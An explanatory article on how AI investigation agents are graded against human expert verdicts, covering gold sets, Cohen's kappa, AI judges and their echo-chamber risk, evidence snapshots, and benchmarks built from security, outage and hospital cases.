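# Human expert investigations as ground truth for evaluating AI agents, and the echo-chamber risk of AI judges

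## What does it mean to grade an AI agent against human investigations?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own queries and tools. Companies have begun to use such agents for investigations, which involve gathering evidence about an alert, a fault or a case and reaching a reasoned verdict. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams whose agents serve real users. One of those agents helps engineers triage software incidents, and another prepares clinicians' requests for insurance approval.

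Grading an agent against human investigations means comparing its verdicts with those experts reached on the same cases. The experts' verdicts serve as the ground truth, meaning the answers treated as correct for scoring. They can still be wrong, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject. Security work is a convenient first example because analysts already record a verdict on every case they close.

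### From alarm to closed ticket

Suppose an employee signs in from Leeds at nine in the morning, and forty minutes later the same account signs in from São Paulo. No flight is that fast, so the identity system raises an alert for "atypical travel". Microsoft's *How To* guide to investigating risk describes what an analyst does next. She compares the sign-in's application, device, location, IP address and user agent string (text that identifies the browser) with the employee's past activity. She looks for related alerts and for odd behaviour, such as a large download of files from a new location, which would point strongly to an intruder. She checks whether the IP address belongs to the company's VPN, which routes traffic through a server elsewhere and so makes people appear to be where the server is. She also checks travel records, if the company keeps them. Then she asks the employee about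 the sign-in, preferably by phone, since an intruder may control the e-mail account.

Suppose the São Paulo address belongs to the company VPN. The analyst marks the sign-in as safe and adds the address range to the list of known locations, so that the next colleague on that server doesn't trigger the same alert. If the employee had known nothing about the sign-in, the analyst would have marked it as compromised and reset the password. She can also dismiss an alert when the activity was suspicious but harmless, such as a simulated break-in that the company ordered.

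To close the ticket in Sentinel, Microsoft's product for managing security incidents, the analyst must classify it as a true positive, a benign positive (suspicious but expected), a false positive from faulty alert logic, a false positive from faulty data, or undetermined. Here she picks faulty data and writes a line or two in the free-text comment: VPN exit in Brazil, registered laptop, employee confirmed by phone.

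### The same alert, with an agent on it

Now an agent investigates the alert. It queries the sign-in logs, looks up the address and writes a paragraph concluding that the alert is a false positive. To grade the agent, we need a way to tell whether that conclusion is right.

A few kinds of agent work can be checked quickly. A programmer, for example, can compile an agent's code and run tests on it. Pan and colleagues found that most agents have no such signal. A team using an AI agent for insurance learns of its mistakes through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. A wrongly closed login alert is even harder to catch, because an intruder has reason to stay hidden and the company may never find out. Without a quick check, someone has to supply the correct answers to grade the agent against.

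The answer key can come from real expert casework. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of fraud analysts who label a set of transactions once, after which developers can compare any model's predictions with those labels. A collection of cases with expert answers is called a gold set. Turning a closed ticket into a fair test takes some care, as the next section explains. A gold set lets developers test an agent on work as it really arrives, including cases with incomplete logs, but building one takes a lot of expert time. Pan and colleagues heard of months spent collecting and labelling data in regulated fields. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) puts human grading at 24 to 36 minutes per customer-service conversation, or 10 to 15 conversations in a working day. At that rate, one person would need between 67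 and 100 working days to grade a thousand cases. Login alerts may well go faster, but the order of magnitude explains why people look for methods that need less expert time.

A synthetic test is cheaper to make. A person or a model invents a case with a fictitious employee, a fictitious attacker, and a log containing the attacker's traces. The correct answer is known because the author planted it. Teams can share such tests without exposing anyone's records, and they can produce as many examples of a rare attack as they like. But the test includes only what its author thought to put in.

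The cheapest way to grade an agent without an answer key is to use an AI judge, a language model that grades the output of an AI system. It can grade the agent's paragraph within seconds, even if nobody has labelled the case, so it can be used on live work. But its opinion about whether an investigation looks sound is weaker evidence than a phone call to the employee. The ground truth is still human if the judge only checks whether the agent's verdict matches the one in the analyst's closed ticket, but without that ticket the judge's own opinion becomes the ground truth.

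### The verdict and the path to it

Most alerts are harmless, so an agent can often be right by luck. If it closes the São Paulo alert as a false positive without looking up the address, its verdict matches the analyst's, and a grader who compares only verdicts gives it full marks. But an agent that skips this check will also close an alert when the address belongs to a thief.

To catch this, a grader needs the trace, which is the step-by-step record of what the agent did, as opposed to its final answer. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 people by a company that sells tools for building agents, 62% had tracing detailed enough to inspect single steps. Only 52% ran evaluations on test sets, so some teams evidently record traces but don't run these evaluations.

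Path grading is the harder of the two. Huyen compares it to chess, where anyone can see who won but judging a single move takes skill. Good analysts may check the same things in a different order, or skip a check that an earlier one made pointless, so a grader cannot mark down every departure from the expert's route. Most of the half-hour per case that Singh and colleagues report went to grading the path. Reviewers read each conversation alongside a version of how it should have gone and counted the turns the agent took to recover from each speech-recognition error.

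The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that an ordinary AI judge scores only the material in front of it and cannot gather missing evidence. If the agent's report states that the address belongs to the company VPN, the judge can assess whether the conclusion follows, but it cannot look up the address. The survey also describes a newer kind of judge, itself an agent, that carries out checks before giving a verdict. Those checks help with facts a query can settle, but they do not establish whether the employee was in Leeds.

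### What 98% agreement can hide

The obvious way to score an agent against expert verdicts is to measure how often it agrees with them. On security alerts, this score makes the agent look better than it is. Suppose the experts judged 50 of 1,000 alerts malicious, and the agent catches 35 of those and wrongly flags 5 harmless ones. It agrees with the experts on 98% of the alerts despite missing 15 of the 50 malicious ones.

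| | Agent: malicious | Agent: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts: malicious** | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| **Experts: harmless** | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| **Total** | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The agent and the human investigators agree on 980 of 1,000 alerts (35 + 945), or 98.0%. An agent that labeled every alert harmless without opening any logs would still agree with the investigators on 95.0%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how far agreement exceeds what two graders would reach by chance if each kept to their usual proportions of verdicts:

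kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts call 5% of alerts malicious and the agent calls 4% malicious. By chance, both would say "malicious" on 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% of alerts and "harmless" on 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2%, for a total chance agreement of 91.4%. Observed agreement is 98.0%, so kappa is (0.980 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.77. The agent that flags nothing gets a kappa of 0.

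Even the kappa of 0.77 does not show the share of attacks the agent missed, which a security chief would ask for first. The agent missed 15 of 50, or 30%. Kappa gives no special weight to missed attacks. If the agent had instead missed 5 attacks and raised 15 false alarms, the share missed would have fallen from 30% to 10%, but agreement would have stayed at 98.0% and kappa would have risen only to 0.81.

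Raw agreement and kappa can also rank two results in opposite orders. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models respect research-integrity norms, an AI judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 90.8% of 997 responses. That is well below 98.0%, but kappa was higher, at 0.857, because the verdicts were less lopsided. Together, the agreement rate and kappa imply chance agreement of about 36%.

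The same statistic can measure agreement between people. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent experts give the same verdict, usually corrected for chance. Kappa measures this for two raters, and a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, also works with more raters and with missing labels.

### Where AI judges came from

The practice got its name and its best-known evidence from research on chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to know which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, but called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and had GPT-4 vote on the same pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%. Including ties,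 the figures were 66% and 63%.

These are raw agreement rates. Two random voters would agree half the time without ties and a third of the time with them. Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, lowers GPT-4's 85% without ties to roughly 0.70 and its 66% with ties to roughly 0.49. The larger problem with applying the result to investigations is that the votes recorded preferences. Two people can prefer different answers without either being mistaken, but whether the São Paulo sign-in came from the employee is a matter of fact. The paper's results on questions with a right answer were less encouraging. In a small math test, GPT-4 passed wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, and the paper includes a problem it could solve when asked separately. When GPT-4 first worked out its own solution and was then shown it as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

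AI judges spread anyway because, as Huyen explains, they are fast, easy to use and fairly cheap, and they work where no labels exist. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) traced this growth in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, using 3,334 papers on text generation from four research conferences. Fewer than 1% used an AI judge before 2023. By 2025 the share was 46%, ahead of human evaluation at 43%, but only 16% of that year's papers explicitly checked the judge against people. Language models read the papers for this count. On whether a paper used an AI judge, their merged answer matched the human annotators' on about 95% of 110 papers.

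People who build products still use human checking more than AI judges. In *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), a survey of 1,048 of them that allowed several answers, 61% relied on manual review or "vibe checks" (forming an impression from some outputs), 41% used an AI judge, and 27% had a gold set or other fixed test set. Pan and colleagues found that 74% used human checking and 52% used AI judges for deployed agents, though only 31 people answered that question. In their interviews, every team with an AI judge paired it with human review. Both surveys relied on industry volunteers, so the percentages are rough.

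### The echo chamber, and how to measure a judge

In evaluation, an echo chamber is a loop in which AI systems confirm one another without any independent human verdict. For example, a model might write synthetic login alerts with their answers, an agent running on the same model might investigate them, and a judge from the same model family might grade the reports. If that family treats any VPN address as harmless, the VPN addresses in the synthetic cases will be harmless, the agent will close those cases, and the judge will approve. The agent will get excellent scores but miss an attacker who rents a VPN.

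*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of attempts to get web pages cited in AI search answers, calls the echo-chamber problem "circularity" and says the risk is greatest when one model both does the work and scores it. This is a form of self-evaluation, which means grading an AI system with the same model or a close relative. Self-evaluation makes an echo chamber more likely, but models from rival companies can also form one if they share a blind spot and nobody checks for it. A team that regularly tests its AI judge against human judgments avoids this circularity, even if the judge does nearly all the grading. The survey accepts an AI judge as "a measured instrument", but evaluators still have to decide what to measure.

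The two main measures of an AI judge are its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of work experts accept that the judge also accepts. Specificity is the share of work experts reject that the judge also rejects. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, recommends the same pair as the true positive and true negative rates. In the example of 1,000 alerts, experts would accept 980 of the agent's verdicts and reject 20. A judge that approves everything would agree with them 98.0% of the time and have a sensitivity of 100%, but its specificity would be zero because it would pass all 15 missed attacks and all 5 false alarms.

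Calibration means adjusting an AI judge to match expert verdicts and measuring the mismatch that remains. The experts should provide blind labels, meaning they give their verdicts without seeing any AI verdict on the same case, because a confident AI verdict can sway a tired analyst. The team should also keep some cases out of all tuning and use this held-out set only for the final measurement. Otherwise the judge may fit the examples it was tuned on and fail on new alerts. Common practice is less strict. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes teams that compare the judge with experts on a convenient sample, report the agreement and then discard the human ratings. It also warns that high agreement does not prove that the judge and the experts are rating the same thing.

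A calibrated judge can also drift, which means that what its score measures changes over time while people keep reporting it the same way. Huyen imagines an application that scores 90% one month and 92% the next. The application may have improved, or a colleague may have fixed a typo in the judge's instructions and made the judge more lenient. If separate teams run the application and the judge, the application team may never hear about the change.

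## How is a closed case turned into a test for an agent?

To turn a closed ticket into a test, developers must give the agent the same alert and logs the analyst had at the start, and hide the recorded outcome until the agent has committed to a verdict. For the São Paulo sign-in, they would supply the sign-in history, the address records and anything else the analyst could have opened that morning, but withhold her comment about the VPN exit. The evidence usually takes more work to recover than the verdict, because the logs expire while the ticket stays on file.

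### Choosing cases that have an answer

Many closed cases are useless as tests because nobody found out what happened. Resolve AI's *Building agents for on-call and incidents?* calls this the hardest part of testing agents on software outages. Engineers often write the report and close the incident without establishing the cause.

*Measuring accuracy*, a documentation page from incident.io, which sells software for handling outages, lists two conditions for scoring the company's agent on a past incident. The engineers must have established the cause, and the agent must have offered a hypothesis before they did. An agent that answers later might only be repeating what the engineers had already written.

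Published reports need the same filtering. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) built tests from the reports that cloud companies publish after an outage. The team looked at nine providers and dropped three whose reports mostly gave too little detail about causes and repairs. They also dropped Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose reports were thorough but numbered only 17. From the other five they kept 950 incidents, 911 of them with a stated root cause. They also removed duplicates, because one fault can spread through connected services and produce several reports, and would then count several times in the score.

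Keeping only the cases where engineers established a cause changes the mix, because they are more likely to establish one when the logs are good or the damage justifies a long search. An agent will therefore probably do better on these cases than on all the cases it handles in service.

### Recording the cause, and how deep to go

The answer to a login alert is one of a few categories, while the answer to an outage is an explanation, which can be shallow or deep.

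Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has an agent called Bits Investigation that looks for the causes of outages. Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* describes how the company turns incidents into tests for it (SRE is site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running). Each test, which Datadog calls a label, consists of the root cause, hidden from the agent, and a snapshot of the signals available when the problem occurred. In one of Barton's examples, the root cause is that a Kubernetes pod, a small unit of running software, ran out of memory and the system killed it.

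That explanation could go further. If a faulty release had used up the memory, an agent that found the release would deserve more credit than one that stopped at the dead pod, but a shallow label gives no basis for scoring them differently. Datadog later aimed for causes that would pass a "5 Whys" review, in which engineers keep asking why until they reach the underlying fault. By its own measure, the quality of its root causes rose by roughly 30%. With a longer causal chain recorded, the company could also grade the agent's path, including how close it came to the answer and whether it investigated deeply enough.

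Human records often stop early. *Measuring accuracy* says that engineers sometimes stop investigating once the service is running again, so incident.io doesn't mark its agent down for a plausible claim that the record doesn't cover. This avoids penalizing an agent that investigated further than the engineers did, but invented details can also go unpenalized. A separate problem is that expert verdicts can be wrong.

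Developers also need a rule for comparing the agent's explanation with the recorded one. incident.io imagines an engineer acting on the agent's diagnosis. The diagnosis scores 0% if it sends her to the wrong part of the system, and 35% if it names the right part but leads to work that wouldn't have fixed the problem. It scores 65% if she would reach the fix after finding one missing piece herself, and 100% if nothing is missing.

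Tran and colleagues used simpler measures, which compare the wording and general meaning of the model's answer with those of the reference answer. They acknowledge that an answer can score high on similarity and still name the wrong cause. Their sample case, a Gmail outage in April 2022 that followed a configuration change, shows one way this could happen. The reference answer names the change, then repeats two sentences about delayed and rejected e-mails almost word for word from the description of the outage's impact. The model is given that description, so it can match part of the reference answer by restating the symptoms.

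### Freezing the evidence

Developers could avoid old logs by running the agent on fresh tickets alongside a person. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, did this at a university security center, where two of them worked as entry-level analysts. They handled eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with an agent's help. When the manual pass came first, the assisted pass took 56% less total time. When the assisted pass came first, it took only 4% less than the manual pass that followed. The researcher already knew the case by the second pass, so the order mattered at least as much as the agent. Eight tickets is also a very small sample, and developers can't rerun them on a later version of the agent once the logs are gone.

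The alternative is to preserve the evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of presenting an outage to an agent. A fixed bundle of logs gives every agent the same evidence, but someone else has already gathered it, so the agent never has to decide where to look. A live system lets the agent make that choice, but the same fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next, so two agents may face different problems.

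Wang and colleagues use a state snapshot. Once a fault has taken hold, software runs all the supported queries against the broken system and stores the replies. The agent later chooses its own queries, as it would on a live system, and gets the stored replies back. The 754 cases come from deliberately breaking two demonstration applications, not from real investigations, but they do show what a snapshot involves. For the larger application, an average case holds 1,708 stored replies and takes up about 9 megabytes.

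The test system logs every query, so graders can also check how the agent reached its answer. In 33.1% of cases on the smaller application, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the evidence for it.

### Datadog's clean snapshots

Datadog turned to snapshots after simpler tests proved inadequate. Early on, its engineers had the agent start each investigation with the name of the affected service, taken from the alert. The change helped in the handful of cases they tried, but it also pulled in many irrelevant signals, and investigations of unrelated problems got worse without any test failing.

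Testing each of the agent's tools separately didn't catch this kind of fault, because the agent could fetch the right data from several tools and still blame the wrong component. The engineers also tried rerunning live investigations, but the systems had since changed and the data had expired.

The engineers settled on snapshots that preserve queries instead of raw data. For the pod that ran out of memory, the snapshot records where to find the memory measurements, container logs and release history. They use the snapshot to build a simulated environment, isolated from every other case, and run the agent inside it.

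The first snapshots contained only the signals connected with the root cause. The agent did better on them than in real investigations because the developers had done part of the work by leaving out unrelated signals. In the São Paulo case, an agent given only the sign-in and the list of company VPN addresses would almost certainly check the list. On a normal morning, that list would be one source among dozens, alongside a failed backup, a colleague's mistyped password and an unrelated alert from the same office.

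So the engineers added noise by including components that shared a platform, team or monitor with those in the causal chain, or that merely had a similar name. They couldn't widen the old snapshots where the underlying data had expired, so they discarded many labels and regenerated them with a broader scope. The pass rate fell by roughly 11%, and the number of labels fell by 35%.

Barton doesn't say whether the 11% drop is relative or in percentage points. The set of labels also changed, so some of the drop may come from different cases rather than the added noise. A cleaner experiment would run the same agent on the same cases with and without the extra signals. Barton says the wider snapshots made test results predictive of the agent's behavior in production, but gives no figures. Still, a drop is what one would expect, and the company accepted a lower score and a smaller test set in exchange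 for the wider snapshots.

Datadog has since greatly expanded the set. According to a post on its blog, *The Monitor*, it collected incidents from hundreds of its own teams, and the people who had responded to them supplied the labels. It later began using customers' feedback on the agent's investigations as well, with the agent drafting the labels, and this raised the rate of label creation about tenfold. Engineers test a change on the types of case it should affect, and every week Datadog runs the agent on the full set, which now has tens of thousands of scenarios. In one instance, a new way of reasoning about tools looked very good on a small subset, but the full run exposed a regression.

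### Removing later knowledge and personal data

Engineers write post-incident reports with hindsight, so their description of the problem can reveal its cause. Tran and colleagues kept only the details available when the incident was first reported and deleted sentences that gave away the cause or the repair. Deciding which sentences state the cause takes some judgment. Two annotators marked up each report independently, and their agreement (kappa) on the summary, cause and repair was 0.89 to 0.91 for reports from Microsoft Azure and two Google services, but only 0.63 to 0.64 for those from GitHub and Atlassian.

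Logs can also reveal the answer. If the log snapshot for a login alert runs two hours past the alert, it may include the password reset that the analyst ordered after finding an intruder. Cutting the logs off at the alert prevents this, but also removes activity that she could have watched while she worked.

Personal data is a harder problem, because much of it is evidence. Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, released GUIDE, a large archive of Microsoft customers' security incidents. To protect the people and companies in it, the team first replaced sensitive values with hashes, scrambled codes that stay the same wherever a value recurs. The team then replaced the hashes with random identifiers and added noise to the timestamps.

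An agent can still notice that one identifier appears in several alerts after the identifiers are replaced with random numbers. But it can't look up who owns the São Paulo address if that address has been replaced, and enough noise in the timestamps would prevent it from calculating that no flight could cover the distance in forty minutes. A company that tests an agent on its own premises can keep more of the original data. Banstola and colleagues ran their model locally so that no data had to leave the university's network.

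### Rare cases and the held-out set

A random sample of closed tickets is mostly routine work. A rare attack may appear once or not at all, although catching such attacks could be the main reason for buying the agent. Datadog sorts its cases by technology, problem type and difficulty, and adds more where the agent is weak. It looks for hard cases in negative feedback and writes some to test abilities the agent doesn't have yet.

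Including a larger share of unusual cases makes the test more useful for finding faults, but the average score no longer reflects how well the agent would do in ordinary work. Suppose 90% of a company's alerts are routine and 10% are unusual, while the test set contains equal numbers of each. An agent that gets 95% of the routine cases and 55% of the unusual ones right will score 75% on the test. On the company's real mix of alerts, it would score 91% (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 55). To estimate performance in real work, developers have to weight the score for each type of case by how often that type occurs.

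The developers then set some cases aside for testing, which they can choose in several ways. Freitas and Gharib put 70% of GUIDE's incidents in a training set and 30% in a test set, with the same balance of verdicts, organizations and alert types in both. All the incidents come from the same two weeks. The split therefore tests how well a model handles similar incidents from the same organizations and period, and gives little evidence of how it would handle a new customer's incidents or next year's attacks.

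Splitting the cases by date gives a stricter test. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) used 304 published hospital cases and hid the newest 56 from the developers until the methods were finished. Journals publish such cases with their answers, so a language model may have read them in training. Most of the 56 appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so memory is an unlikely explanation for good results on them.

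A held-out set also loses its value with use. If engineers adjust the agent every week based on the results, they are tuning it on those cases. A platform like Datadog's, which engineers use to guide development, would need a separate set that they rarely test against.

### Staging the incident again

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) avoids expired logs and personal data by re-creating incidents. The researchers, who work at AWS, took 129 incident patterns from anonymized records of the company's security response work. For each pattern, their software builds a similar cloud environment, attacks it from an outside account and collects the resulting logs. A language model then writes variations with different names, regions, times and techniques. Security engineers review these variations and reject about 15%. The finished benchmark has 794 cases, of which 475 are attacks and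 319 are harmless.

The team knows which cases are attacks because it carried out the attacks itself, rather than taking the answers straight from the original tickets. When the original case was a false positive, the team replayed it with a real attack in the same setting. It built the harmless cases separately, using legitimate activity that looks suspicious, such as an administrator's routine work. The experts mainly contributed the list of findings that a thorough investigation should produce. One of five security engineers labeled each case and a second reviewed it. They agreed on 94.2% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.87.

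Begimher and colleagues use three metrics:

- **Triage accuracy (M1)** consists of the share of attacks that the agent identifies and the share of harmless alerts that it dismisses.
- **Novel findings (M2)** covers facts that were missing from the alert and that the agent could learn only by querying its tools. An agent that rewords the alert earns nothing here. A program counts a finding as a match if its wording overlaps enough with the engineers' version, and its decisions agreed with human annotators' 91.3% of the time. The team had also tried a language model for the matching, but annotators often disagreed with its decisions.
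- **Tool use (M3)** is the share of the expected tools that the agent called. Their agent called all of them in every investigation, so the team made this metric optional.

The agent caught 97.1% of attacks, missing 14 of 475, and dismissed 73.4% of harmless alerts. It produced 5.67 novel findings per case on average.

| Attack type | Cases | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts dismissed | Expected novel findings covered |
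|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force (password guessing) | 194 | 99.3% | 61.0% | 35.7% |
| Unauthorized access | 298 | 97.3% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Misconfiguration | 175 | 94.0% | 82.7% | 25.2% |
| Malicious file execution | 127 | 96.3% | 47.8% | 18.0% |
| All | 794 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 41.9% |

Some of these figures are inconsistent. Weighted by the number of harmless cases, the four dismissal rates average about 69%, not the reported 73.4%. The overall coverage of novel findings equals that of the best category, which can't be right if all the rows cover the same kind of cases. The paper also reports that 64.6% of attack cases have at least three novel findings and 68.4% have at least five, but the second share can't be larger than the first. The detection rates are consistent, so the result for caught attacks is more reliable than the results for depth.

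The paper compares the agent with human analysts, who by its estimate catch 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. Those estimates come from records of daily operations, where analysts work under time pressure. The comparison is indirect because nobody gave the 794 cases to human analysts.

The share of an agent's alarms that are false also depends on the mix of cases. Attacks make up 60% of the benchmark, but customers in Freitas and Gharib's study graded only 19% of their incidents as true positives. If the agent kept the same detection and false-alarm rates on 1,000 incidents with the study's mix, it would raise about 184 correct alarms and 215 false ones. More than half of its alarms would be false, compared with 16% in the benchmark.

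Restaging also makes the cases less ambiguous. Every harmless case contains clear evidence of innocent intent, so the agent never gets one that an honest analyst would close as undetermined. The evidence comes from CloudTrail, the AWS log of actions taken on a cloud account, which doesn't record what happens inside a machine. Begimher and colleagues attribute the poor coverage of malicious files to this gap, since an agent can't find a running program that isn't in its logs.

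### Hospital cases that answer questions

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used difficult hospital cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as teaching material, with the findings already selected and arranged. Giving a model the whole article would test whether it can draw a conclusion from those findings, but not whether it can decide what to ask and which tests to order, as a doctor must.

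In one medical benchmark, the agent gets two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file, including the diagnosis, and reveals a finding only when the agent asks for it specifically, without interpreting it. Each test adds its estimated price to a running total, so an agent that orders every test ends up with a high total cost.

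The published cases don't include results for every test an agent might order. At first the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" to requests for missing results, but this signaled that the agent had departed from the original doctors' investigation and discouraged it from pursuing other reasonable lines of inquiry. The Gatekeeper now invents a plausible result and doesn't mark it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, some taken from the cases and some invented, and flagged eight as potentially problematic, though none of the eight revealed the diagnosis.

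That review supports the claim that the invented results are plausible, but it can't establish what the patient's test would have shown. The model that invents the results also has the diagnosis, so they will probably fit it better than real ones would. Real results are sometimes misleading, and an agent that has practiced on better-fitting ones may rely on a misleading result too readily.

On the 56 newest cases, 21 practicing physicians averaged 19.9% correct, with tests costing $2,963 per case. OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6% of all 304 cases correctly, with tests costing $7,850 per case. Microsoft's system, which has one model play a panel of doctors, reached 85.5% at $7,184. The physicians were all generalists and couldn't use search engines or other references, so the gap is larger than it would be in ordinary practice. o3 also graded the diagnoses, including its own, though physicians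 checked a sample of its grades and mostly agreed.

The choice of cases causes a bigger loss. Journals don't publish cases in which the patient turned out to be fine, so every patient in the benchmark is ill. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false positives. The equivalent in security would be a test in which every alert is an attack.

### Using the archive as it is

The simplest design takes closed tickets in bulk and compares the agent's verdicts with the recorded ones. This keeps the real mix of work and provides a very large sample. The GUIDE dataset contains 13 million pieces of evidence and a million incidents from 6,100 organizations, and each incident has a verdict from that organization's own analysts.

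Microsoft released the dataset in 2024 to train and test conventional classifiers, and it suits them better than agents. Each piece of evidence is a row in a table with 45 columns, such as the type of alert, the file name and the country. An agent can't open another log or follow up a lead, and the table doesn't record why the analyst reached a verdict. The dataset also leaves out ungraded incidents. Freitas and Gharib note that analysts don't grade every type of incident, which biases the models trained on their verdicts.

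The verdicts also mean different things in different companies. When the Microsoft team tested its classifier in the region that GUIDE comes from, 81.1% of the errors involved benign positives, a category with no standard definition. The paper describes wrongly dismissed attacks as rare, at 2.4% of all incidents. But the classifier dismissed 220 of the 1,149 true positives in the test, or 19%, so the 2.4% is misleading in the same way as the 98% agreement in the earlier example.

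*A Guide to Orchestrating End-to-End Investigations with AI* is a marketing post from Swimlane, which sells security automation. It claims that the company checked its agents case by case against roughly 35,000 human investigations from its internal security team, including the analysts' notes. The post gives no agreement rate or error rate. Swimlane also used the same archive to tune the agents, and the post doesn't mention keeping any cases apart for testing. Unless Swimlane did so, a good match would partly show that the agents had learned the archive.

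The post sensibly recommends collecting tickets that explain why the analyst closed or escalated a case, and warns that one-word notes are a documentation problem to fix first. A ticket marked only "benign" can test the agent's verdict, while one that mentions the VPN exit, the registered laptop and the phone call can also test whether the agent checked the right things.

### Evidence that nobody collected

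All of these designs have a problem when the agent requests information that the original investigator never looked at. Suppose the analyst recognized the VPN address and closed the ticket without phoning the employee. An agent that would have phoned may be more careful than she was, but the record doesn't include what the employee would have said.

*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (2023), a medical statistics paper, examines how to use past cases to evaluate agents that choose which information to acquire. If the analyst checked the VPN list and made the phone call, the evaluator can replay the case for an agent that does both, either one or neither, by withholding whatever the agent doesn't request. If she checked only the VPN list, the case can test an agent that checks the list or does nothing, but it can't directly test one that phones.

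The evaluator can partly make up for this by giving more weight to cases with fuller records. Suppose analysts made a phone call for half of the alerts on executives' accounts and a tenth of the others. To estimate how an agent that always phones would perform, the evaluator uses only the cases with a phone call, counting each executive's case twice and each other case ten times. This restores the original mix of accounts.

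The method works if recorded facts, such as the type of account, explain which cases got a phone call. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random", and a companion paper, *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (2023), notes that evaluators need additional techniques when it fails. It will often fail in investigations, because an experienced analyst may phone when something about the alert bothers her and never record what it was. The cases with phone calls would then be more suspicious than the rest in ways that weighting by account type cannot correct.

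A broad snapshot taken early reduces the problem for machine records, because the logs exist whether or not the analyst opened them, and the developers can store them. Restaging the incident can produce more logs if the team turned on the right logging. Neither method helps with the phone call, because no employee is there to answer it. A model could play the employee, as the Gatekeeper plays the hospital, but then the model's guess becomes part of the evidence.

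Snapshots can also mislead an agent that asks for data that wasn't saved. In Wang and colleagues' system, a query outside the stored set returns an error or an empty result. If a search for other sign-ins from the same address came back empty on a real system, that would be mild evidence that the alert is harmless, but in a snapshot it may only mean that nobody saved the data. Wang and colleagues keep a case only if the agent can reach all the facts needed for the diagnosis, but the agent may still draw a false conclusion from an empty result. An explicit message that the data was not preserved would be safer, though it could act as a hint, like the Gatekeeper's "Not Available".

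As a partial remedy, *Measuring accuracy* describes a separate score, called reach, that measures whether the agent got to the evidence it needed. In its example, a database had run out of connections, and the only sign of this was in a database that the agent couldn't access, so the agent could reason perfectly and still miss the cause. With only the accuracy score, the developers might spend weeks rewriting the agent's instructions when they needed to connect the agent to the database.

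## How far can the experts' verdicts be trusted as the right answer?

A closed ticket records what one analyst decided with the time and evidence she had. If she is busy, she might close an alert about a login from São Paulo because the address is on the company's VPN list, without phoning the employee. But an intruder with a stolen password can use the VPN too. The log that would have exposed him may have expired before she looked, or may never have been turned on. If she typed only "benign" in the comment field, a later reader can't tell whether she checked carefully or guessed.

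If an analyst wrongly marks an employee's sign-in as compromised, the employee loses access and complains, and someone corrects the record. But if she wrongly closes an alert, the mistake may never be discovered, so the errors that remain in an archive of past verdicts are more likely to be missed attacks than false alarms.

More time and fuller logs would not remove every doubt about the experts' verdicts, because two competent analysts can disagree about the same evidence. For example, one might escalate an odd sign-in, while the other might watch the account for a day.

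### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose an agent gives the right verdict on 95% of cases, while the experts' labels are right on 90%. There are two possible verdicts, and the agent's errors have nothing to do with the experts'. The agent matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%). It therefore appears to be right 86% of the time. In general:

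apparent accuracy = (agent accuracy × label accuracy) + (agent error rate × label error rate)

A flawless agent would score 90% against these labels, an agent that is right on 95% of cases would score 86%, and one that is right on 90% would score 82%. The gap between the last two shrinks from five points to four, but the better agent still scores higher. A developer who knew the label accuracy could work backward from the 86% score to the true 95%, but developers seldom know how accurate the labels are.

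The assumption that the agent and the experts err independently is also doubtful, especially if the agent learned from the same analysts' tickets. If the agent that is right 95% of the time errs only on cases the experts also got wrong, it scores 95%. If it never errs on the same case as the experts, it scores 85%. An agent that copies all the experts' mistakes scores 100%, higher than the more accurate agent, even though it is right only 90% of the time.

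Analysts' mistakes distort the scores more when attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 alerts include 70 real attacks, and the analysts caught 50 and closed the other 20 as harmless. Their labels are 98% correct. A flawless agent would flag all 70 attacks, but 20 of those flags, or 29%, would be scored as false alarms. An agent that repeated the analysts' 20 mistakes and made no others would get a perfect score.

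### A second opinion

The usual remedy is double labeling, in which two experts judge each case without seeing each other's verdicts. If they disagree, a third expert decides the verdict, a step called adjudication.

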